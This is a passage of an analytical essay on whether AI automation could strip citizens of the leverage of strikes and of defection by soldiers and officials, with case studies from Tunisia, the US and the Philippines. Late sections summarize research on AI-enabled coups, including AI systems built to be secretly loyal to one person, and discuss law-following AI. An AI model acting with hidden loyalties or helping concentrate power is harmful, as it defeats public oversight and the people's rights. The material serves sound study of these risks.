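### The Norwegian exception

Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the world's most secure democracies. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. If a country can become rich from oil without its government turning against its people, perhaps it can do the same with AI.

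The usual reply is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that oil's effect on democracy varies between countries. In Drago and Laine's summary, most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

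This reply is less gloomy than it first appears. It means an autocracy can't use Norway as a model, but the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, is already a rich democracy. On this evidence, the country starts closer to Norway's position than to Angola's.

Norway's institutions survived a large new source of income, but its government still needed its citizens' work. Most state revenue still came from other sources, and people still taught the classes, policed the streets and ran the ministries. If organizations do rest on the state's material dependence on its people, as the 2026 LessWrong post suggests, Norway's example can't show whether they would survive without that dependence.

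### Work that people might keep

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that machines will make people useless. Even someone who is worse at everything has a *comparative advantage*, meaning a task at which they are least far behind. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. If the person cooks for an hour, the machine can spend six fewer minutes cooking and write ten more reports. So it makes sense to employ the person as a cook, even though the machine cooks ten times faster.

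The example shows that people could still do useful work, but not that the work would pay well. An hour of the cook's work is worth a tenth of a machine-hour. If chips and electricity are so scarce that a machine-hour rents for $200, the cook can earn up to $20 an hour. If it rents for $1, nobody will pay the cook more than ten cents an hour. The objection is therefore strongest if AI is very capable but remains expensive to run.

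The same calculation shows that workers' leverage is limited if machines can switch tasks quickly. The government would lose only a tenth of a machine-hour for each hour the cook refused to work. Today the loss from a walkout can far exceed the wages involved, because replacements are hard to find and take time to train. Comparative advantage might therefore save jobs without preserving much of L.

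Carvalho doubts it would save even the jobs. People who compete with AI might stop investing in new skills and have fewer successful people to learn from, so their productivity could fall while the machines improve. People also need food, land and energy. If machines could produce more with those resources, replacing people could become cheaper even in the tasks that suit them best.

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human being. Many parents, for example, would presumably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that this demand might remain while the state lost its incentive to fund schools. Their argument holds only if parents can't pay for teachers themselves. Parents with a good income from some other source could hire them, so the outcome depends on who owns the AI.

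### Taxing and owning AI

Voters in democracies could act while they still have power, by taxing AI profits or by having the state buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. Norway's state-owned oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. 80,000 Hours lists this kind of response among the reasons power might stay distributed, arguing that the electorate, civil society and the media all have power today and will try hard to keep it.

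Drago and Laine object that countries compete, so a state that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. Carvalho adds that elites who no longer need workers would have no incentive to support such payments. This point is weaker if the payments are set up early, while elites still need workers and votes. But voters may not see the urgency. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, while only 28 percent expected an impact on their own job.

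Making the arrangement last is a harder problem. A citizen's share in an AI fund is a promise on paper, like the right to form a union. If the public later loses its leverage, a government could cut the dividend or take back the shares, and the people who lived on them would have little left to withhold. Labor has the advantage, as Hadshar pointed out, that a government can't simply transfer it to someone else.

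Income also doesn't guarantee control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the best handouts to well-off, mostly content voters, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Ownership would protect organized groups better if it came with real votes over how the AI is used, and better still if no single official could cancel those votes. Early public ownership seems the most promising objection, but it mostly delays the enforcement problem.

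### Rivalry among the powerful

Control of AI may spread out without anyone planning it. If AI does not greatly speed up AI research, companies may be unable to keep a large lead over each other, and 80,000 Hours suggests that strong competition could give ordinary customers access to ever better models. That would make it harder for one company to dominate a country.

Competition among AI companies wouldn't necessarily keep a government dependent on its people. Carvalho notes that rulers and their people could stop depending on each other even if AI companies had no lasting protection from competition. Twenty companies selling cheap AI labor could replace clerks as thoroughly as one could. Access to good AI might help people organize, but it doesn't give them anything to withhold that the state would need.

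Divisions among elites are a stronger reason for hope. Generals, billionaires, judges and party leaders all stand to lose if one of them takes all the power. Ball draws on the same idea from the American founders, who tried to check ambition with ambition, and favors a balance of power over the most radical decentralization. Some elites might also hesitate to rely on AI in a grab for power because it could turn on them.

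Money alone has not always kept a ruler in office. In the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation of the 1979 Iranian Revolution, which Smith and Waldner cite, the Shah had plenty of oil income but no alliance with any independent social class.

Still, competing elites seek the public's support only when the public can add something, such as votes, fighters or money. If machines supplied the fighters and the money, votes would be the main thing the public could still offer, and they would matter only where elections still decided who governs. Elsewhere, rival elites might protect one another's property but not the unions. The research on organizational rights supports this possibility, since the groups studied mostly protected their own members.

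### What current data can show

Most governments still depend on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor's share of US income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a falling labor share worldwide and AI-related investment's contribution to US growth, but acknowledges that this does not show workers have become economically irrelevant. AI agents can already do a lot, but governments have not come close to replacing the people who staff and fund them.

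These facts are evidence against the view that rulers have already stopped depending on their people. They are much weaker evidence about a later stage, because people's leverage need not fall steadily as automation advances. Suppose that collecting taxes takes ten steps and machines can do nine. If the officials who do the tenth walk out, no money comes in, so fewer people can now cause the same loss. Their pay and leverage might even rise, but both could collapse once a machine can do the tenth step. Employment and labor's share of income might look healthy until shortly before that happened.

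Unemployment figures also leave out people who have given up looking for work. The labor share can exaggerate workers' loss of importance. It could fall because a few companies had become very profitable, even if the country still could not function without its workers.

Forecasts don't settle the timing either. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the date for automating all occupations was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that the respondents had no firm view. They also answered before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. Hadshar says in the 80,000 Hours interview that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving today. She is concerned about systems that can do nearly all human work.

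Better evidence would measure dependence directly. Researchers could track how much of a state's revenue comes from wages and household spending, and how long its essential services could run if a particular group of workers stayed at home. If that time rose from days to months, the state would have lost much of the dependence that the argument describes, even if everyone still had a job.

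## Unions and the power to strike

A strike tests how much a government or an employer depends on people's work by withdrawing that work for a while. The harm it does depends on which work stops, how soon someone else can do it, and how long the strikers can live without pay. AI affects all three, and some workers may benefit at first.

### What a strike costs

Suppose a port earns $5 million a day and employs 1,000 people. If they all walk out, the port loses that $5 million a day and saves perhaps $300,000 in daily wages, which is small enough to ignore here. If managers and newly hired crews could get the port running again after 20 days, the strike would cost it at most $100 million.

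The strikers have to last that long. A union with $9 million in its strike fund can pay each of the 1,000 members $150 a day for 60 days, which is much longer than the port needs to replace them. With only $1.5 million, the union would run out of money after ten days, and the port could wait. The most a strike can cost is therefore roughly

daily loss × the shorter of the strikers' endurance and the time needed to replace them

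The port may settle much sooner, especially if it would go bankrupt within a week. Often nobody stops work, because both sides can estimate this in advance.

Strikes affect a government differently from an ordinary employer. A strike by passport clerks saves the government their wages while the public waits for passports, but a strike by customs officers loses the treasury money. A general strike, in which workers in many industries stop work together, also creates a political risk that an ordinary employer doesn't face. It shows everyone that the ruler can't keep the country running, and his rivals may decide to replace him.

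But a government, unlike an employer, can ban the strike, jail the leaders or order soldiers to drive the trucks. It can also blame the union for the empty shops, and some people will agree.

### Why leverage can rise before it falls

Suppose AI and machines take over 90 percent of the port's tasks. The 100 remaining workers repair the cranes and handle the cases the software can't, and no container moves without them. The same strike fund would now support the strikers for 600 days. In the invented figures below, the result depends mostly on how hard these workers are to replace.

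| Situation | Workers | Loss per day | Days to replace them | Most the strike can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | $5 million | 20 | $100 million |
| Machines do 90% of tasks, and the remaining skills are rare | 100 | $5 million | 40 | $200 million |
| Machines do 90% of tasks, and a contractor has substitutes ready | 100 | $5 million | 4 | $20 million |
| Machines can do nearly everything | 20 | $250,000 | 40 | $10 million |

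In the second row, a tenth of the workforce can do twice the damage by striking. This leverage probably won't last, because a port that loses $200 million to a strike by 100 people has a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Striking may therefore make the workers lose their leverage sooner.

Leverage rises in this example because the port's tasks form a chain. Many offices work differently. If a ministry decides 10,000 permit applications a day and AI handles 9,000 of them from start to finish, a strike by the remaining staff stops only the other 1,000. The staff's leverage falls steadily as automation advances, unless they keep a step that every application must pass through, such as a legally required signature. Even then, the government can usually change the law that requires it.

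AI can also make strikers easier to replace without taking anyone's job. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. The least experienced agents improved most, and the most skilled gained little. Such gains help new employees, but they would weaken a union whose power comes from the years it takes to learn the job. This is an inference, since the study didn't involve a strike. If a replacement became useful in two weeks instead of six months, for example, the time in the formula would be shorter.

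### Tunisia's UGTT

Chilton and Versteeg's case study of the right to unionize is about Tunisia, whose main labor confederation, the UGTT, has had more political influence than most unions. Founded in 1946, the UGTT used strikes to fight French colonial rule and has since alternated between bargaining with Tunisia's own rulers and resisting them. One act of resistance, the general strike of January 26, 1978, ended with dozens of casualties and union leaders in prison, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tunisia Syndicates Call for Biggest Strike Within Public Sector Institutions*.

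The Arab Reform Initiative's *Between Resistance and Fragmentation* credits the union's survival largely to its structure. Under the autocrat Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the government won over part of the national leadership but never fully controlled the regional and sectoral branches. When protests broke out in the inland town of Sidi Bouzid in December 2010, the national executive negotiated with the regime while local unionists spread the protests to the big cities and held rolling strikes. Ben Ali fled in January 2011. The strikes were only one of the reasons, but it helped the protesters greatly that the union already had a network in the places they needed to reach.

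In 2013, political assassinations and a deadlock between parties nearly ended Tunisia's transition to democracy. The UGTT, the employers' confederation, the bar association and the Tunisian Human Rights League brokered talks known as the National Dialogue, and received the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize for doing so. The UGTT's ability to stop the economy presumably helped persuade politicians to attend. The union also had a critical role in drafting the 2014 constitution, which guaranteed the rights to form unions and to strike.

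In their chapter *Right to Unionize*, Chilton and Versteeg argue that Tunisian unions used the constitution strategically to protect their rights. This fits their theory, but the UGTT was powerful before the 2014 clause and helped to write it, so it's hard to tell how much the clause added.

The UGTT faced a harder test when President Kais Saied, elected in 2019, suspended parliament in July 2021 and began ruling by decree. One poll that week found 87 percent support for his actions. The union largely supported them too, though never wholeheartedly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). In May 2022 it refused to join his national dialogue on a new constitution, and in June it held a nationwide strike over proposed subsidy cuts and wage freezes. But it did not tell members to boycott the constitutional referendum, because its leaders feared splitting them. The organization with the most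 leverage in the country thus held back while Saied was removing the institutions that might have been its allies.

Tunisia's UGTT union could still strike effectively in 2025. That summer it led a three-day transport strike that paralyzed land travel across the country, according to The New Arab's *Tunisian president's supporters protest against UGTT union amid rising tensions*. President Saied's supporters then rallied at the union's headquarters, which the union described as an attack. The government ended the secondment of public employees to union work and moved against the automatic deduction of dues from their salaries, and the authorities arrested prominent union leaders. On October 21, a general strike over pollution largely paralyzed the region of Gabès, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia* (2025). The New Arab's *Tunisia's powerful UGTT union faces existential battle as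 government dismantles civil society* (2025) put the crowd at 100,000.

In December 2025 the union called a nationwide strike for January 21 in response to the president's crackdown, according to Reuters' *Tunisia's main union calls nationwide strike as president's crackdown escalates* (2025). The union then nearly collapsed, as its members had been fighting over term limits for its leaders since a 2021 congress abolished them. EU SEE's *Resignation and subsequent withdrawal of resignation of the General Secretary* reports that Noureddine Taboubi, the secretary general, resigned on December 23 and returned on January 14. The union postponed the strike, according to Ahram Online's *Leader of Tunisia's main union steps back from resignation*.

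In the earlier inequality, L had hardly changed, because Tunisia needed its drivers, teachers and nurses as much in January as it had in July. But p, the chance that they would act together, had fallen. Saied contributed to the fall with arrests and financial pressure, but the union's leaders caused much of it themselves. Surveys from 2024 also show that Tunisians trusted unions less than the president, the police or the army, which made it easier for Saied to present strikes as a waste of taxpayers' money.

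In March 2026 the union elected Slaheddine Selmi, who had belonged to the minority opposing Taboubi on its executive. He first said he wanted to restart talks with the government (Africanews, 2026). By September the union was demanding the release of jailed unionists and reaffirming its congress's decision to hold a general strike (Marzouk, 2026, *Ugtt : grève générale maintenue, libération des syndicalistes exigée*). On October 17 it led thousands of people in a protest that Amara (2026), in *Tunisians stage biggest protest in years against President Saied*, called the largest against Saied in years. Opposition parties from across the political spectrum marched with lawyers, doctors, journalists and unemployed people.

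The union has since called more marches in Tunis. Fethi (2026), in *UGTT : Une marche syndicale à Tunis le 5 décembre*, describes relations with the authorities as very tense and reports that Selmi considers this one of the most delicate periods in the union's history. A march set for December 17 is meant to defend public and individual freedoms, according to WKB (2026), in *L’UGTT annonce une marche nationale le 17 décembre*. This march is a partial exception to the pattern in which organizations protect only themselves, although the government had begun to attack the union before it took up the wider cause.

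None of Saied's methods required AI. A union can lose much of its power while its members still do work the country can't do without, so a forecast based only on jobs would not capture this danger. But the UGTT was able to recover in 2026 partly because its members could still withhold essential work. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) reported that the union had given notice of a three-day fuel transport strike in late November, which threatened the whole country's supply. Self-driving tankers would remove that threat, however united the union was.

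### What automation has done to unions so far

The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, shows what happens to a union when employers no longer need its members' work. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (Reiber, Chator and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a union that technology destroyed completely. In 1962 and 1963 its New York local helped stop the city's main newspapers from publishing for 114 days. Computers then made typesetters unnecessary. In 1974 the local accepted automation in return for lifetime job guarantees for existing members. The deal was good for them but left the union with few new members to recruit, and in the 1980s what remained of the national organization merged into a larger union.

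Automation's effect on overall union membership is much harder to isolate, because over the same decades factories moved abroad, employers fought unions harder and work shifted to services, where unions had always been weaker. Membership can also grow in unlikely places. Baristas at a Starbucks in Buffalo, New York voted 19 to 8 to unionize in December 2021, and workers at hundreds of other stores petitioned to do the same. Reiber and colleagues report that nearly 500,000 American workers unionized within two years. But membership figures are a poor measure of the leverage that protects rights, because café workers can win better conditions from their employer while a government could withstand a long strike by them.

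### Bargaining over AI

Unions that still have leverage can use it to slow the replacement of their members. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organization Politico had broken its journalists' contract by introducing AI tools without the required notice and bargaining.

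The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a clause on digital replicas in 2025, after a strike against video game companies that lasted almost a year. Companies need performers' consent to make digital replicas of them, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without such a clause, a company could keep making new material with an actor's replica while the actor was on strike. Because the clause protects the union's power to strike, it may be worth more to the union over time than a pay rise.

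Like constitutional rights, these agreements depend on somebody to enforce them. An arbitrator can do so while courts function and the company wants to obey the law. When the contract expires, the union must win the clause again, possibly with less leverage than before. A contract with a port company also doesn't bind the government. Unions would do best to negotiate while their members are still hard to replace, and the dockworkers' contract runs only until 2030.

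### When the government is the employer

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order removing collective bargaining rights from about a million US federal workers. A 1978 law gives most federal employees these rights but lets the president exclude agencies that mainly do intelligence, investigative or national security work. Trump applied the exception broadly, including to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but spared police officers and firefighters. A White House fact sheet said some federal unions had "declared war" on Trump's agenda, which suggests national security was not the only motive.

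The unions sued. A district judge blocked the order for one of them in April 2025, but an appeals court let it take effect in May. In August the Department of Veterans Affairs ended most of its union contracts. The unions also turned to Congress, and in December the House of Representatives voted 231 to 195 to restore bargaining rights, with 20 Republicans in favor. The bill still had to pass the Senate, and then it needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

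This is an imperfect test of Chilton and Versteeg's theory, because the US Constitution has no clause on unions and the 1978 law contained the exception that Trump used. But it does show how unions fare when they have to rely on courts and votes, since federal employees may not legally strike. When air traffic controllers struck anyway in 1981, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and others. In 2025 the unions' lawsuits delayed the government in places, and their allies in Congress made the order politically awkward, but neither stopped agencies from canceling contracts.

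Courts and votes are a real substitute for strikes, but they work slowly, and unions in Tunisia under President Kais Saied can rely on them much less.

### New bottlenecks

An economy run by AI would still need people, at least for a time, to supply its chips, electricity and data centers, and these workers might gain the leverage that others lose. Marciniak describes how narrow some of these bottlenecks are. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. In parts of West London, where they contributed to a shortage of grid capacity, developers heard that some new housing might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

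But Marciniak expects control over such bottlenecks to empower states and corporations. Workers would share in that power only if they could stop the supply, and how quickly a strike takes effect matters. A strike by electricians who build data centers would delay next year's capacity, but existing data centers would keep running. A strike at a chip factory would hurt more as existing chips wore out or became obsolete, but most strike funds would run out long before then. Power station and grid workers could do damage within hours, but they would also cut off homes and hospitals, which would give a government a popular reason to forbid the strike.

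Location is a further difficulty because much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place in Taiwan and South Korea. A union there could put pressure on distant governments, but it has little reason to risk its members' jobs for the rights of American teachers. New bottlenecks probably let some workers keep some leverage during the transition, but it would be surprising if they reliably used it for everyone else.

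### The staff of AI companies

The people who build AI systems are a small workforce, but they might be better placed to object to how governments use them. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that researchers and engineers at AI companies have bargaining power because demand for their skills far exceeds supply, and that a shared culture has helped them act together. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse without the employees having gone on strike.

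The clearest display of this leverage came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within days. The staff could overrule the people who formally controlled the company, but they used that power to restore its leader, and many of them had shares whose value was at stake.

Reis also finds some evidence that resistance has weakened in recent years, even as AI companies have taken on more military work. Dissenters with valuable skills can move to another company, which is easier than organizing and leaves the remaining staff more likely to agree with management. Most are not in a union that could keep them together. They may also be among the first workers to lose their leverage, because companies would no longer depend on them if the AI they are building learned to do the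 rest of their research.

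## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders

A government that responds to a strike by arresting the strikers needs people to sign the warrants, make the arrests, guard the prison and, if a crowd gathers outside it, decide whether to shoot. *Defection* means refusal by soldiers, police or officials to carry out a ruler's orders. It gives organized groups leverage that doesn't depend on their own members' jobs. Even a congregation of pensioners, who have no jobs to strike from, can have considerable leverage if soldiers' mothers belong to it.

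### Why people refuse

In 2000, Serbians from across the country converged on Belgrade to demand that President Slobodan Milošević leave power. Police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), officers later gave explanations such as thinking they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth adds that the officers saw their long-term interests as lying with the protesters rather than with Milošević.

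Organized groups can strengthen both motives. A union's march is likely to include brothers and neighbors of the police. A bishop can tell a Catholic soldier that firing on unarmed people is a sin. An opposition party that might govern next year can promise to prosecute officers who shoot and let those who don't keep their jobs. An official asked to sign an illegal detention order also has to consider that a later government could see the signature.

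Soldiers also face a coordination problem. A soldier who refuses an order alone may go to prison, but a ruler can hardly imprison a whole battalion, so each soldier tries to guess what the others will do. A huge crowd or a public appeal from someone they all respect makes refusing safer, because each soldier has more reason to expect the others to refuse too. Refusing is also safer if the crowd is unarmed. Stephan and Chenoweth point out in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that soldiers who surrender to an armed rebel group risk being killed by it.

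### The Philippines in 1986

President Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972. Communist guerrillas fought him for years but persuaded few soldiers to change sides. The 1983 assassination of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino, who was under military escort at Manila's airport, damaged Marcos more. About 2 million people turned out for the funeral procession. Business leaders began organizing weekly demonstrations, and Catholic bishops who had partly cooperated with Marcos denounced his government's abuses.

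Marcos called an early election for February 1986, expecting to win, by fraud if necessary. Aquino's widow, Corazon, ran against him, and a citizens' group trained 500,000 volunteers to monitor the vote. Two days after the election, about 30 computer operators walked out of the official count, saying that the published totals did not match their data. Marcos declared victory anyway. Corazon Aquino then led a rally of 2 million people, a little over 3.5 percent of the population, and called for civil disobedience. People went on strike, boycotted the state media and withdrew their money from banks that belonged to Marcos's friends.

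The military mutiny began separately. A group of discontented officers linked to the defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, had planned to attack the palace. When the government discovered the plot, the plotters barricaded themselves in two military camps, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. Marcos still had the tanks to crush them. Archbishop Jaime Sin asked the public to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands of civilians, including nuns and priests, stood between the tanks and the camps. The troops withdrew and the mutiny spread across the country. On February 25, US military helicopters flew Marcos out.

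The first defections came from a failed coup plot, not from the crowd. The crowd kept the defectors alive long enough for others to join them, because Marcos could no longer end the mutiny without killing nuns on television. The United States also mattered a great deal. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, Marcos agreed to go only after Washington made clear it would stop the aid that kept him in power. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, add that American pressure for the early election had helped create the conditions for the uprising.

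### How much defection adds

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that mostly sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth count a defection only when security forces' obedience to orders broke down on a large scale, so a few deserters would not qualify.

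Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, such a breakdown multiplied the odds of success by about 46. For a campaign with a 20 percent chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), that would raise the chance to 92 percent (odds of 46 to 4). This is a very large effect, though with so few campaigns the true figure could be much smaller. The study found no significant effect for violent campaigns.

The study can't show that defection caused the victories. It records each campaign in its peak year and does not track the order of events, and soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

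Only 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved a large breakdown in the security forces. In several of the European revolutions of 1989, officials and other civilians withdrew their support even where soldiers did not, which the study's measure does not count. A ruler whose soldiers obey every order could therefore still be vulnerable if clerks, judges or bankers refuse to cooperate.

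Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) reexamined *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book-length version of Chenoweth and Stephan's study. Crabtree and Holbein found that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to its statistical models could alter others. They concluded that the evidence gives no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan's website has carried an updated erratum and corrected tables since April 2026. Dahl and colleagues, citing Dworschak's *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), also say that reclassifying a handful of campaigns can change the conclusions.

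This dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence is more effective than violence. It doesn't refute the link between defection and success, which the case studies also support, but the figure of 46 deserves little weight.

### The 3.5 percent rule and the fall in success

The 3.5 percent rule, which Chenoweth presented in a 2013 talk, is that governments have almost always given way when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. Smaller movements can also win. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed after reaching the threshold, and Chenoweth now calls it a rule of thumb. In a 2020 paper quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth writes that organization, leadership and momentum are probably as important as large numbers and often come before them. A movement that can bring out 3.5 percent of a country has usually built strong organizations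 already, and these may explain much of the success attributed to the size of the crowd.

In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is nearly 12 million people. The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on June 14, 2025, among the largest in the country's history, drew an estimated 2 to 4.8 million.

Campaigns have also become less successful. Harvard Magazine reports that civil resistance succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s and less than 34 percent of the time since 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page about Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010. The second figure presumably covers a narrower set of movements.

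Dahl and colleagues tested the decline using data on mass campaigns for democracy from 1900 to 2019. They estimated how much a campaign raised a country's chance of becoming a democracy during the campaign or in the two years after it, and allowed this effect to vary over time. The effect was clear only from the early 1980s to about 2014. For most of the twentieth century, mass protest made rulers more likely to fall but rarely led to democracy. Since about 2010, it has not reliably made rulers more likely to fall either. Most of the decline would disappear only if roughly ten of the failed campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, so a little bad luck is unlikely to explain it.

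Chenoweth thinks a decline in defections is one of the main causes. Governments train soldiers and police to resist appeals from the crowd, purge officers of doubtful loyalty and sometimes bring in foreign soldiers, who are much less likely to have relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, for example, and Russia sent them to Kazakhstan.

Dahl and colleagues agree that elites now seem to have weaker reasons to desert a ruler, and suggest that better monitoring of potential challengers may be one cause. They also stress international politics, because the United States became less willing to abandon friendly autocrats and China offered other autocrats an alternative source of support. They find little sign that smaller crowds or harsher physical repression explain the change. The average size of campaigns grew after 2010, and autocracies facing them used less violence in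 the 2010s than in the 1990s.

It is troubling for organized groups that rulers have already defeated mass movements with human soldiers. Bahrain is probably the closest existing parallel to a state with automated forces, because its enforcers included people with few ties to the protesters, and the protest movement lost even though its participation exceeded the threshold of 3.5 percent of the population. But this is only one case, and Bahrain's rulers had other advantages, including rich allies.

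Defection doesn't guarantee that rights will survive, either. Chenoweth makes this point about Egypt in Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017). Egypt's elites abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 without committing to competitive elections. Soldiers who can refuse to protect a ruler can also take power themselves, as Egypt's army did in 2013. Sudan's uprising removed President Omar al-Bashir, but in 2021 the military dissolved the council meant to lead the country to democracy.

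### What automation changes

Automation reduces the number of people whose refusal matters and lets a ruler choose them more carefully. Suppose one soldier in a hundred would fire on any crowd if ordered, so an army of 50,000 has 500 such soldiers. If holding the capital takes 5,000 soldiers, the ruler must also rely on 4,500 who might refuse. If machines cut the number needed to 200, he can fill every post from the 500, provided he can identify them.

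Each of those 200 would have more power than an ordinary soldier, much as the last few workers in an automated port can each do more damage by striking. But the ruler would have chosen them because they were unlikely to use that power on the public's behalf. They might still use it for themselves, so the ruler would have some reason to worry about a coup.

Some of these jobs would disappear sooner than others. Surveillance is easy to automate because much of it is reading and listening. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989 in a country of 16 million, and software could now do much of their work. Administrative work is also vulnerable to automation. A clerk can refuse to freeze a union's bank account, but the refusal has no effect if software can process the order instead. Arresting people and clearing streets require physical force, which is harder to automate.

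There might therefore be several years in which a ruler knew almost everything about his opponents but still needed police officers to arrest them, and those officers could refuse. However, software could also be reading the officers' messages, so the ruler could find out which ones were wavering and transfer them before a march.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Coup leaders have always needed other people's help, and AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to that person. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and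 use it to help with weapons, hacking and political strategy.

These dangers can reinforce each other, and a coup need not be obvious. A leader might use obedient AI in government to watch and harass opponents until elections meant little. Davidson and colleagues add that the new rulers could replace strikers with AI, and later their own supporters too, which ought to make potential supporters hesitate.

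The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It does not assume that only one company has such AI, that the country is already a dictatorship, or that developers have failed to control what they build. A coup leader could want AI that developers have succeeded in controlling, because it would reliably follow its owner's instructions.

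Davidson and colleagues believe that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, let independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to take over. The researchers concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expect that some would be hard for the leader to remove alone. A supplier might, for example, build its terms of service into the system.

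### How far automation has gone

As of December 2026, no government appears to have replaced most of its soldiers or police with machines. Drones had become central to the war in Ukraine by 2025, but people still piloted most of them, and both armies depended on hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Remote control puts soldiers farther from their victims, which may make orders easier to obey, but the soldiers can still refuse.

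Governments have been more open about their plans for office work. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, cite a February 2025 Washington Post report in which a US official who was following the work of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, said its ultimate goal was to replace the human workforce with machines. In March, the Guardian reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, would call for AI to take over some of the work of civil servants. These reports show an ambition to automate government work, but not that it has been automated. A fall in the number of government employees would not show that either, since a government can dismiss people without automating their work.

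Administration could change quickly once a government decides to rely on AI agents, so officials may start to lose the power to refuse orders long before robots patrol the streets.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace people who can refuse illegal orders, developers could build the machines to refuse such orders too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this and call it *law-following AI*. A law-following agent would be loyal to its users only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which would also obey illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties, especially in government, where officials often have legal immunity and victims may be unable to sue.

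Older proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating particular rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can already read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could search for the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before giving an agent public power, governments should verify that it will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

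The agent would also need to know what it was taking part in. An order to arrest every union leader is obviously suspicious, but a ruler could ask one agent to list the people who attended certain meetings, another to find their addresses and a third to schedule police vehicles. None of these tasks is obviously illegal. Human clerks can miss the pattern too, though they sometimes learn of it by talking with colleagues.

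Someone must decide which laws an AI agent has to follow and what they mean. O'Keefe's early post on the idea, *Law-Following AI 1*, proposes that AI obey some defined set of rules rather than every law. The later article suggests using core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In ordinary cases the agent would interpret the law itself, in a way shaped by whoever trained it. A court could decide disputed cases, but that takes time, and a ruler may have appointed the judges.

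A ruler can change the law. Ferdinand Marcos's declaration of martial law in the Philippines gave many of his arrests a legal basis, and the officers who later mutinied against him were breaking the law. A tank controlled by law-following AI might have stopped for the nuns outside the mutineers' camps, but it would not have joined the mutiny. Law-following AI would reproduce only part of the protection that human soldiers provide, because they can refuse even a lawful order if they find it shameful or have a sister in the crowd.

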